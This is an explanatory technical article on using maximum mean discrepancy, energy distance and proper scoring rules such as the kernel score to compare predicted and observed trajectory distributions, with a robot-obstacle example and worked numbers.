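# Maximum mean discrepancy for comparing predicted and observed trajectories

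## What is being compared when predicted trajectories are judged?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions that can be estimated from samples alone. It can be used to check models that generate possible futures, such as where a car may go at a junction, how a fish population may rise and fall, or how the atoms in a crystal may move. Such a model gives different answers when run twice from the same situation, and both may be reasonable. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the generated futures occur in the same proportions as the real ones, which comparing one predicted path with one observed path cannot show.

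### A robot with two ways round an obstacle

A robot drives towards a goal with an obstacle halfway. It may pass on the left or the right, and nothing visible beforehand determines which. Huang (2026) built a small simulator of this scene for *MDN-VJEPA*, a paper on models that predict several alternative futures at once. With the distance from start to goal set to 1, the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.18. If the robot steers straight ahead, a hidden coin flip bends its route so that it passes safely on one side or the other, 0.24 from the obstacle's centre, with a little random wobble.

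The simulator records twelve successive positions of the robot. Together they form a trajectory, a sequence of states or observations over time that the evaluator treats as one object. Each position has two coordinates, so this trajectory is a list of 24 numbers, or a single point in a 24-dimensional space. The context is the information the forecaster receives before it predicts, which can include the history, the starting state and any planned actions. Here it is the starting position and a steering command. In driving, it would include the road map and the recent movements of everyone nearby.

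A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment evolves, usually given an agent's actions. Running it step by step, with each predicted state as the start of the next step, produces one trajectory, called a rollout. Many rollouts from one context approximate the model's probability distribution over trajectories. The environment also has a distribution over trajectories. For the robot steering straight ahead, it puts half of the probability on a narrow bundle of routes to the left, half on a bundle to the right, and almost none in between. An evaluator wants to compare these two distributions. Both depend on the context, so a different steering command changes the routes and their probabilities.

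### Errors against a single route

Suppose a forecaster must predict a single sideways position for the robot when it is level with the obstacle, and an evaluator scores the forecast by its squared error. The forecast "left" is correct half of the time and off by 0.48 the other half, so its average squared error is about 0.115. A forecast of dead centre is always off by 0.24, so its average squared error is about 0.058. Dead centre is the middle of the obstacle, where no robot ever passes, yet forecasting it gives half the error of forecasting a route that half of the robots take.

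Other numbers would give the same result. For any outcome Y with mean m, and any forecast a,

E|Y − a|² = E|Y − m|² + |m − a|²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, so the mean always has the lowest expected squared error, even when it is an outcome that cannot happen. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) make the same point in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, where they explain that squared error is suited to estimating the average outcome in a given context, and that estimating the whole distribution of outcomes takes another family of scores. Even a generative model that knows the odds exactly and draws one route at random will pick the wrong side half of the time, so its average squared error is twice that of the mean forecast, which runs into the obstacle.

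The difference matters when a planner acts on the forecast. Huang trained one model on the simulator and gave it to two planners. The first judged each steering command by the average predicted route and collided in 55.6% of runs. The second sampled routes from the model's full distribution, averaged their costs, and collided in 0.25%. The geometry explains most of this gap. Steering straight ahead is safe, but the average of its two possible routes goes through the obstacle, so the first planner rejects it. A command that shifts both routes about 0.22 to the left brings the average just clear. But it also moves the right-hand route from 0.24 off centre to 0.02, into the obstacle, and the simulator sends the robot to the right in somewhat more than half of the runs under that command.

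Many trajectory benchmarks use plain distance instead of squared distance, averaged over the time steps or taken at the last one. This changes the best single forecast from the mean to the median, which is not much better. With even odds, every point between the two routes has the same average error as the routes themselves, including points on the obstacle. With odds of 70 to 30, the best forecast is the more common route, and the other is left out. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a more general version of this result. If a model predicts several weighted routes and is scored on the weighted average of their errors, it does best by putting all the weight on one point, the geometric median of the true routes.

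Random fluctuations raise the same difficulty even where there is no fork in the road. In *Learning effective stochastic predator and prey dynamics across physical and biological systems*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) fitted models with two parts, an average motion and a random disturbance around it. On a test system with known equations, they found that short-time trajectory error alone could not show whether the disturbance was right, so they also had to compare distributions.

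A popular fix is to let the model offer several candidates and count only the closest. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, describe the usual form in driving benchmarks, where a model submits six routes for each road user and the evaluator measures how far the nearest endpoint lies from the true one. A model that offers both left and right now does well, as it should. But the error also falls when the model simply gets more draws. In *EgoDex* (2025), a large set of videos with tracked hand movements, a deterministic model had an average error of 4.4 cm with one draw and a generative model had 5.1 cm. With ten draws, the same generative model ranked ahead with an error of 3.8 cm, while the deterministic model, which gives the same answer every time, stayed at 4.4 cm.

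Fixing the number of draws removes that trick but leaves another problem. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) found that when N is large, the distribution with the lowest best-of-N error is roughly the square root of the true density, rescaled. A one-dimensional test with 256 draws from a bell curve gave a matching result. If robots went left nine times for every time they went right, the forecaster with the lowest error would give odds of about three to one, scoring better than the true distribution by being too spread out. The evaluator also picks the closest candidate after seeing the outcome, which no planner can do.

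Knoche and colleagues conclude that models should first learn a good predictive distribution and then choose their six routes separately for each benchmark. This is sensible, but it does not settle how to check the distribution itself.

### What the evaluator has to work with

Nobody sees the environment's distribution directly. Evaluators see samples from it, and the way those samples attach to contexts decides what they can measure.

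Sometimes the evaluator has only two pools of trajectories, one observed and one generated, such as a warehouse's log of ten thousand passes around the obstacle and ten thousand more produced by a model. The evaluator can then use a distance between distributions that needs only samples. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) explain that scientists need such distances because, for many generative models and simulators, no one can calculate the probability that the model gives to a particular outcome. Matching averages and spreads is not enough, as the guide shows with three distributions that have the same mean and equal variances along each axis but different shapes. The guide covers four distances, including MMD and one that uses the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two pools apart.

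However, the distance between pooled predicted and observed trajectories does not measure whether each prediction fits its own context. Suppose a robot always passes on the left in one corridor and on the right in another, and the two corridors have equal traffic. A model that swaps the sides generates the right mixture of routes, so the distance between the pools is zero even though every forecast is wrong. Keeping the context attached to each sample helps. In the predator–prey study, Huang and colleagues do this by comparing pairs of successive states, where each simulated pair shares its starting state with an observed one.

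More often there are many contexts, each with a single observed outcome. A given Tuesday's weather happens once, and a recorded car took only one of the turnings open to it. *EnScale* (2025), which presents a method for adding local detail to the output of global climate models, evaluates that method by comparing each observed value with a whole predicted distribution and averaging over many such pairs. One pass on the left is compatible with odds of 50 to 50, 90 to 10 or even 10 to 90, so it can't show how far a forecast is from the truth in that context. An evaluator can instead use a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast against one outcome and has the best expected value when the forecast is the true distribution. Over thousands of passes, a forecaster that gives 90 to 10 when the odds are even will get a worse average score than one that gives even odds. Waghmare and Ziegel describe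 the resulting procedure, which is to score competing forecasters on the same observations and rank them by average score, with lower being better. Such a ranking is often all an evaluator needs.

Evaluation is easiest when the evaluator can run a simulator repeatedly from the same context. The simulator then provides as many samples from the true distribution for that context as the budget allows, so the evaluator can measure a distance for each context separately instead of pooling samples from different contexts. Huang's robot experiments use a score when there is only one realised outcome and a distance when both distributions can be sampled.

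*Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests a fast learned substitute for simulations of many interacting individuals. At each of twenty parameter settings per task, it uses MMD to compare fresh simulator runs, reduced to eight numbers per trajectory, with 100 outputs of the substitute. It then subtracts the MMD between two batches of simulator runs, because two finite batches from the same source never match exactly.

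*Speculative Sampling For Faster Molecular Dynamics* (2026) tests a shortcut in which a fast model proposes each step of an atomic simulation and a slower model checks it. In theory, the pair generates trajectories with the same distribution as the slower model alone. The paper used MMD to compare sets of 1,000 ten-step trajectories of a block of 108 copper atoms from each model, and repeated this with three random seeds. Each trajectory is a list of 6,480 numbers, the positions and momenta of all the atoms at all ten steps.

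Both studies use a simulator as the reference, so a model that matches it closely predicts real-world behavior only as well as the simulator does.

### Kernels

MMD requires the evaluator to choose a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are, here two trajectories. The most common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical trajectories and drops towards 0 as they move apart. Two left-hand routes that differ only by some wobble get a value close to 1. A left-hand and a right-hand route get a value close to 0 if the kernel's length scale, the bandwidth, is well below the gap between the two bundles. With a very large bandwidth, every pair of routes would get a value close to 1.

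Maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions of routes using only the average similarity between a generated route and an observed one, between two generated routes, and between two observed routes. If a model always predicts the path through the obstacle, its routes closely resemble each other but don't resemble any observed route. A model that always predicts going left does better because its routes resemble half of the observed ones, but they are still more similar to each other than the observed routes are to each other. If a model predicts the right routes with the right probabilities, a generated route is on average as similar to an observed one as two observed routes are to each other. The comparison doesn't require labeling routes "left" or "right", or pairing each prediction with the outcome it was supposed to match.

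## How is maximum mean discrepancy defined and calculated?

The three average similarities combine into a single number. Let p be the distribution of observed trajectories and q the distribution of trajectories that the model generates. Write x and x′ for two independent draws from p, y and y′ for two independent draws from q, and k for the kernel. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD²(p, q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

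where E stands for the average over the random draws. Evaluators compute this version, but it explains neither the name nor why the result behaves like a distance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, published in 2006, started from a different definition and derived the formula from it. They wanted a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A companion paper, Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues, in *Integrating structured biological data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, used the same idea to decide whether biologists can safely merge two datasets. The standard reference is now the longer treatment by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

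### The largest gap between two averages

Suppose f assigns a number to each trajectory, such as the robot's sideways position when it is level with the obstacle. If p and q are the same distribution, f has the same average under both, so if the averages differ, the distributions differ. The average sideways position doesn't distinguish the model that drives through the obstacle from the true distribution, because the true routes pass on either side with equal probability and also average to zero, but the average squared position does. Two distributions are identical exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both, which suggests searching all such functions for the largest difference in averages.

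With finite samples, that search can't show how good the model is. Unless an observed trajectory and a generated one coincide exactly, some continuous function equals +1 at every observed trajectory and −1 at every generated one, so the gap is 2 for any model. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) note in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* that estimates based on this class of functions are not guaranteed to approach the true distance even as the samples grow. The search therefore has to exclude functions that can change so abruptly.

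The kernel supplies the restriction. Choose some trajectories z₁, z₂ and so on, give each a weight aᵢ, and add up the kernels centred on them:

f(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(zᵢ, t)

With a Gaussian kernel this is a sum of smooth bumps, some pointing up and some down. The size, or norm, of such a function is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

For this to make sense the double sum must never be negative, whatever the points and weights. Kernels with that property are positive definite, and the Gaussian kernel is one of them. These sums, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k. Maximum mean discrepancy is the largest gap that any function in this space with norm at most 1 can produce:

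MMD(p, q) = max [ E f(x) − E f(y) ] over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

Under a Gaussian kernel, the limit on the norm means that a function's values at two trajectories x and y differ by at most √(2 − 2k(x, y)), which is close to zero when the trajectories nearly coincide. The limit therefore excludes functions that jump from +1 to −1 between neighbouring routes.

### The distance between two mean embeddings

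The search is unnecessary because the problem has an exact solution. Each trajectory x has a feature vector φ(x), often infinitely long, and the kernel k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ is the inner product of two feature vectors. Every function f in the space is also a vector, and its value at x is ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. The average of f under p is therefore ⟨f, μ(p)⟩, where μ(p) = E φ(x) is the average feature vector, called the mean embedding of p.

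The gap that f produces is then ⟨f, μ(p) − μ(q)⟩. Among vectors f of length at most 1, the one pointing in the same direction as μ(p) − μ(q) makes this inner product largest, and the result is the length of the difference:

MMD(p, q) = ‖μ(p) − μ(q)‖

So the largest gap in averages equals the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring that distance gives ⟨μ(p), μ(p)⟩ + ⟨μ(q), μ(q)⟩ − 2⟨μ(p), μ(q)⟩. Since ⟨μ(p), μ(q)⟩ = E k(x, y), and likewise for the other two terms, this is the formula with three average similarities. An evaluator can therefore compute it from the kernel alone, without the feature vectors.

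The derivation also identifies the function with the largest gap, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. Up to rescaling, it is

w(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t)

The witness function tends to be positive where observed trajectories are denser than generated ones, and negative where generated ones are denser. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with 20,000 samples, comparing a bell curve with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. For a trajectory forecaster, the same calculation can show which routes contribute to a large discrepancy.

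### A worked example

The robot's choice can be reduced to one number. Suppose the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the model always predicts 0. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2σ²))

with bandwidth σ = 1. Two observed outcomes agree half of the time, with similarity 1. Otherwise they are 2 apart, with similarity exp(−2) = 0.135. Their average similarity is 0.568. Two generated outcomes are always identical, so theirs is 1. An observed outcome and a generated one are always 1 apart, with similarity exp(−½) = 0.607, which the formula doubles to 1.213. Therefore

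MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355

and MMD itself is about 0.595.

The definition by the largest gap gives the same answer. The witness function w equals −0.0389 at both −1 and +1, and −0.3935 at 0, so its average is 0.3546 higher under the observed distribution than under the model's. Dividing w by its norm, 0.5955, scales it to norm 1 and makes the gap between the two averages 0.5955, which is the MMD.

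If we replace the Gaussian kernel with the linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, the model gets a perfect score. The product of two observed outcomes is +1 or −1 with equal chance and averages 0, and every product involving the model's prediction is 0, so MMD² = 0. The linear kernel's feature vector is x itself, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean and MMD is the distance between the two means. For whole trajectories, it is the distance between the average observed path and the average generated path. The linear kernel therefore gives a perfect score to the path through the obstacle, which squared error also favours.

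However, the Gaussian kernel does not always give a realistic route a lower MMD². At σ = 1, a model that always predicts +1 has an MMD² of 0.432, slightly worse than the model that always predicts 0, and only a narrower kernel reverses the order. A model that predicts −1 and +1 with equal chance has an MMD² of exactly 0.

### Characteristic kernels

Adding features is one way to improve on the linear kernel. Bischoff and colleagues consider a feature vector with both x and x², so that MMD also reflects differences in variance. In the example, the average of x² is 1 for the outcomes and 0 for the model that always predicts 0, so MMD² is 1 instead of 0. But a model that draws its predictions from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 would match both features. Its MMD² would be zero even though its most likely predictions lie around 0, where no outcome falls. Adding x³ and x⁴ would detect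 this model's error, but other wrong models would still have an MMD² of zero. An evaluator would need infinitely many features to rule out every wrong model.

Some kernels, called characteristic, have enough features that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Equivalently, no two distinct distributions share a mean embedding. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and it gives the bell-curve model a small but nonzero MMD² of 0.044 at σ = 1. Other examples are the Laplacian kernel, which replaces the squared distance in the exponent with the plain distance, and the Matérn family, which is common in spatial statistics.

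Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference between x and y is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform extends over all frequencies. Another way of writing MMD², which Waghmare and Ziegel give in a general form, shows why. The Fourier transform of a probability distribution, called its characteristic function, identifies the distribution completely. MMD² is a weighted average of the squared difference between the two distributions' characteristic functions, with weights given by the kernel's Fourier transform. In the worked example, the characteristic function at frequency u is cos u for the outcomes and 1 for the model. For σ = 1, the weights form a standard bell curve over u, and the weighted average of (1 − cos u)² is again 0.355. If a kernel put no weight on some band of frequencies, two distributions that differed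 only in that band would have an MMD of zero.

Even with a characteristic kernel, MMD can be small between very different distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for any positive threshold, there are distinct distributions whose MMD falls below it. They construct these pairs from densities that differ by rapid oscillations, at frequencies where the kernel's weights are tiny. An evaluator with the exact distributions could still tell them apart, but with a finite sample from each, random variation may hide the difference.

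### Two estimates from samples

Suppose the evaluator has m observed trajectories x₁, …, xₘ and n generated ones y₁, …, yₙ. The direct approach replaces each average in the formula with an average over the samples:

MMD²(biased) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This estimate is the exact MMD² between the empirical distributions of the two samples, so it is never negative. It is too high on average because the first two sums include the diagonal terms k(xᵢ, xᵢ) and k(yᵢ, yᵢ), which compare each trajectory with itself, whereas x and x′ in the formula for MMD² are independent draws. With a Gaussian kernel, every diagonal term equals 1, the largest possible similarity. The excess shrinks as the samples grow.

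The unbiased estimate leaves the diagonal terms out and divides by the number of terms that remain:

MMD²(unbiased) = (1/(m(m−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The unbiased estimate equals the true MMD² when averaged over many repetitions, but a single value can be negative. Suppose a perfect model of the ±1 outcomes generates one −1 and one +1, and the two observed outcomes are also one −1 and one +1. The samples match exactly, so the biased estimate is 0. The unbiased estimate is 0.135 + 0.135 − 1.135 = −0.865, because once self-comparisons are excluded, the only within-sample comparisons are between opposite outcomes. Negative values like this offset the positive ones that occur when the samples differ by chance. For example, two observed +1s and two generated −1s give an estimate of 1.729. Over all possible draws of this size, the unbiased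 estimate averages 0 and the biased one averages 0.432.

A negative estimate of MMD² means that the samples are at least as alike as two samples from one distribution usually are, not that the code is wrong. Rounding it up to zero would bring back an upward bias. Bischoff and colleagues describe the unbiased version as the usual choice, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) presents it as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. Statisticians who work with distances instead of kernels often prefer the biased version. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, keep the diagonal terms throughout, partly because a quantity that cannot be negative is easier to interpret as a distance. The biased estimate also always has a real square root, so an evaluator can report MMD instead of MMD².

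Neither estimate requires m and n to be equal. This is useful in forecasting, where observed trajectories are often scarce and an evaluator can generate as many rollouts as computing resources allow. When the sample sizes are equal, a slightly simpler unbiased estimate also drops the terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ) and is almost as precise. Some software requires equal sizes. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, point out that tests which choose a kernel from the data often assume equal sizes, so users have to discard part of the larger sample. They extend the theory to remove this restriction.

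Both estimates compare every trajectory with every other. Because k(x, y) = k(y, x), this takes (m + n)(m + n − 1)/2 kernel evaluations, not counting comparisons of a trajectory with itself. A thousand trajectories from each source require about 2 million evaluations, and ten thousand from each require about 200 million. Each evaluation also takes longer for longer trajectories. For the simulated copper block, where a trajectory is a list of 6,480 numbers, comparing two sets of 1,000 with a Gaussian kernel requires computing about 13 billion differences between coordinates, which is little work for a modern processor.

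For much larger samples there are cheaper estimates. The simplest takes two observed and two generated trajectories at a time and calculates

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

The linear-time estimator compares two predicted trajectories with two observed ones, repeats this for each successive group of four, and averages the results. A thousand trajectories from each source need only 2,000 kernel evaluations, but the estimate is much noisier because it leaves out almost all of the available comparisons. *B-tests* (2013) proposes splitting the data into blocks, computing the full estimate within each block, and averaging over the blocks. Even moderate block sizes can make the test much better at detecting a real difference, with a small increase in computation. The linear-time estimator makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is the limit. If trajectories are scarce,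 as observed ones usually are, the full comparison is worth the extra computation.

### Energy distance

Statisticians developed another distance between distributions without using kernels. Székely and Rizzo define the energy distance as

2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two outcomes. The name comes from an analogy with gravitational potential energy, which also depends on the distances between objects. If k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖ replaces the kernel in the formula for MMD², the result is the energy distance, term by term.

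This substitution needs some justification, because minus the Euclidean distance is not positive definite. For a feature vector φ(x) to exist, k(x, x) would have to be its squared length. Here k(x, x) is 0 for every x, which would force every feature vector to be zero. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, resolved the problem by choosing a fixed reference point z₀ and defining

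k(x, y) = ½ ( ‖x − z₀‖ + ‖y − z₀‖ − ‖x − y‖ )

This kernel is positive definite. The two new terms each depend on only one of the arguments, and they cancel in MMD², so the choice of z₀ makes no difference. The first average similarity gains E‖x − z₀‖, the second gains E‖y − z₀‖, and the doubled third one subtracts both. The squared MMD is then half of the energy distance because of the factor ½ in the kernel. Without that factor, the two are equal.

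The identity also holds in reverse. Any positive definite kernel defines a dissimilarity k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y), and half of the corresponding energy distance is the squared MMD for that kernel. For the Gaussian kernel the dissimilarity is 2 − 2 exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)), which levels off at 2 as the distance grows. Once two routes are several bandwidths apart, moving them further apart barely changes it. The Euclidean distance grows without limit, so the energy distance based on it requires distributions with a finite average distance from the origin, while a Gaussian MMD exists for any distribution.

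Rizzo and Székely (2016) explain in *Energy distance* that when ‖x − y‖ is raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but that this doesn't hold when the power is 2. The squared distance ‖x − y‖² differs from −2 times the linear kernel only by terms that each depend on a single argument, and these cancel. With exponent 2, the result therefore depends only on the difference between the two means, as it does for the linear kernel.

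The table shows the exact values for the ±1 outcomes against four models.

| Model's prediction | Linear kernel, MMD² | Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, MMD² | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 0.432 | 1 |
| Bell curve, mean 0, variance 1 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.205 |
| −1 or +1, equal chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The energy distance is the same for "always 0" and "always +1", which matches the earlier result that plain distance error is equal for the two routes and the points between them. Like the Gaussian kernel, it gives the bell curve a much better value than either fixed prediction.

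One advantage of the energy distance is that it has no bandwidth to choose. Converting every coordinate from metres to centimetres makes the distance 100 times larger but doesn't change the ranking of models. A Gaussian MMD would change less predictably unless the bandwidth were converted too. Rescaling only some coordinates, such as positions but not speeds, can still change the ranking under either measure.

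Published values should be compared with care because conventions differ. Székely and Rizzo (2013) use "energy distance" for the expression above, but their 2016 paper uses it for the square root. Some software also includes the factor of ½ from the kernel of Sejdinovic and colleagues. The same models and data can therefore produce values of 1, 0.5 or 0.707.

### What likelihood requires instead

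The traditional way to judge a probabilistic model is by its likelihood, the probability or probability density that it assigned to what happened. The corresponding score is −log q(x), where q(x) is the model's density at the observed trajectory x, and lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the model's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

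Likelihood can be calculated from one observed trajectory per context, without a kernel, bandwidth or rollouts. MMD requires a kernel and, to compare the distributions for a single context, several samples from each, but it doesn't require the value of the model's density q(x). This is useful for simulators with internal random events and world models with a random hidden state. They can produce a trajectory easily, but calculating its probability requires summing over every sequence of hidden events that could have led to it. If a model instead gives an explicit density for each next observation, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of the log densities over the time steps.

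The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be estimated from samples when no density is available, but Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that these estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions.

The logarithmic score also becomes infinite when a model gives no probability to an outcome that occurs. In the worked example, this happens to the model that always predicts 0 whichever real outcome occurs, and to the model that always predicts +1 as soon as a −1 occurs. Likelihood therefore can't show which model is closer to the truth, or whether a model is off by a millimetre or a kilometre. MMD gives finite values in these cases, and their order depends on the kernel.

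A perfect model has a true MMD of 0 in any environment. Its average logarithmic score equals the entropy of the environment's distribution, which measures how unpredictable the environment is and is usually unknown. An evaluator can therefore use likelihood to tell which of two models is better, but can't tell from an average score of 3.2 alone whether a model could be improved.

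## What can be measured when each situation is observed only once?

Many world models generate rollouts without providing a density, so evaluators can't score them by likelihood. In most logs, each context also occurs only once, so evaluators can't estimate a separate MMD for each context. Some proper scoring rules still work because they compare many rollouts with a single outcome.

### Proper scoring rules

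A scoring rule gives a penalty S(q, x) to the forecast q when the outcome is x. Let S(q, p) be the expected penalty when outcomes come from the true distribution p. The rule is proper if

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p)

for all distributions p and q, which means that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the general characterisation of these rules to Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). That paper gives higher scores to better forecasts, but most later work treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better.

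An early example of a strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Brier proposed the penalty (r − o)² for a forecast probability r, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot passes on the left with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. The absolute difference |r − o| is not proper. With that penalty, the correct forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and the forecast of 1 only 0.30, so a forecaster could improve the score by claiming certainty.

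The expected penalty under a proper rule is the sum of two parts. The first, S(p, p), is the expected penalty for forecasting the true distribution, and it depends only on how unpredictable the environment is. The second, S(q, p) − S(p, p), is never negative and measures how far the forecast is from the truth. For the forecast of 1 in Brier's example, the two parts are 0.21 and 0.09.

Suppose a context c arises at random, the model issues a forecast for it, and a single outcome follows. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under a strictly proper rule, the expected penalty over all contexts is lowest only if the forecast equals the true conditional distribution in essentially every context. Only strictly proper rules have this guarantee. With enough contexts, one outcome from each is therefore enough to distinguish a forecaster that issues the true conditional distributions from any other.

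### The kernel score

Let x be the observed outcome, and let y and y′ be two independent rollouts from the model in the same context. The kernel score is

S(q, x) = E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where the averages run over the model's rollouts. The second term lowers the penalty when rollouts resemble the outcome. The first raises it when rollouts resemble each other, so a model that concentrates on one route gets a low penalty only if the outcome is close to that route. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, train generative weather forecasters with scores of this kind. In their notation the forecast is P, its samples are x and x′, and the outcome is y, so the formula reads S(P, y) = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y).

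Its connection with MMD takes one step. Average the score over outcomes x from the true distribution p, then add and subtract E k(x, x′), the average similarity of two independent outcomes:

E S(q, x) = [ E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y) ] − E k(x, x′) = MMD²(p, q) − E k(x, x′)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the expected score is lowest when MMD² is zero. This makes the kernel score proper for any positive definite kernel whose averages exist, and strictly proper for a bounded characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian.

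In the example with equally likely outcomes −1 and +1, E k(x, x′) is 0.568 for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. Subtracting it from the MMD² values gives expected scores of −0.213 for the model that always predicts 0, −0.135 for the one that always predicts +1, −0.524 for the bell curve, and −0.568 for the model with the correct odds. The models' ranking and the gaps between their scores are the same as with MMD².

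The kernel score needs only one outcome per context because it leaves out E k(x, x′), the only one of the three average similarities in MMD² that requires two outcomes from the same context. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, give the example of a question-answering dataset with one answer per question, where the kernel score can be computed but MMD can't. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, adds that MMD is strictly speaking not a proper score, because it needs several samples from the target, although MMD² and the kernel score differ only by a term that depends on the target alone.

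If each context had a second outcome x′, drawn independently of the first outcome x, then k(x, x′) would be an unbiased estimate of the term missing from the score. Adding it to the score would give an unbiased estimate of MMD² for that context. Each estimate would be very noisy, but an evaluator could average thousands of them over contexts.

Without repeated outcomes, the best attainable score is usually unknown, as it is for the logarithmic score. Here the best score is minus the average of E k(x, x′) over contexts, where x and x′ are two outcomes from the same context. For a Gaussian kernel, it is −1 if the context determines the outcome completely, and it approaches 0 if two outcomes from the same context rarely resemble each other. This unknown term cancels when two models are compared on the same contexts, so if they score −0.60 and −0.55, the estimated difference in their average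 MMD² is 0.05. But these scores don't show whether the model scoring −0.60 has removed most of the avoidable error or almost none of it.

### Pooled outcomes and separate contexts

Suppose the context is −1 or +1 with equal chance and the outcome always equals the context. A forecaster ignores the context and predicts −1 or +1 by flipping a fair coin. Outcomes and predictions are then each half −1 and half +1, so the MMD between the pooled outcomes and the pooled predictions is 0 for every kernel.

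The kernel score compares each forecast with the outcome in its own context. With σ = 1, two of the coin-flipper's rollouts have an average similarity of 0.568, and so do a rollout and the outcome. The coin-flipper therefore scores 0.568 − 2 × 0.568 = −0.568 in both contexts. The perfect forecaster always predicts the context and scores 1 − 2 = −1. The gap of 0.432 is the squared MMD between a fair coin flip and a certain outcome. In the earlier example, where nothing in the context predicted the outcome, the same coin flip was the perfect forecast, and it also scored −0.568.

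A forecaster that always predicts the opposite of what the context indicates has a pooled MMD of 0, like the model that swapped sides in the two corridors. The forecaster's kernel score is 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 0.73, which is worse than the coin flip's.

An evaluator can also detect these errors with MMD by comparing pairs of context and outcome. The observed pairs are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), while the coin-flipper produces all four combinations equally often. With a Gaussian kernel (σ = 1) on the pairs, the average similarity is 0.509 between observed pairs, 0.322 between generated pairs, and 0.322 between observed and generated pairs. MMD² is therefore 0.509 + 0.322 − 2 × 0.322 = 0.187. For the forecaster that predicts the opposite, MMD² is 0.748.

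Unlike the average kernel score, this comparison has a known target of 0 for a perfect model, but its value depends on how the kernel treats contexts. If the bandwidth for contexts is very large, all contexts count as the same and the coin-flipper's MMD² is 0 again. If the bandwidth is very small, only pairs with the same context count as similar, and MMD² is half of 0.432, or 0.216. With a hundred equally common contexts instead of two, and the same error in each, the small bandwidth would give about 0.004, which is easy to miss in a finite sample. The gap in average kernel score would still be 0.432, since that score needs no kernel for contexts.

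### Energy score, CRPS and likelihood

Replacing the kernel by minus the Euclidean distance, and halving the result, gives the energy score:

ES(q, x) = E‖x − y‖ − ½ E‖y − y′‖

The energy score's expected excess over the best possible score is half the energy distance between the predicted and true distributions. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average distance from the origin. For a deterministic forecast, the second term is zero, so the energy score is the distance between prediction and outcome. An evaluator can therefore score deterministic and generative models on the same scale. In the first ±1 example, the model that always predicts 0 and the model that always predicts +1 both have an expected energy score of 1, and the model with the correct odds has 0.5.

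The distances can also be raised to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of 2, the formula becomes ‖x − m‖², the squared error of the forecast's mean m, which is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one.

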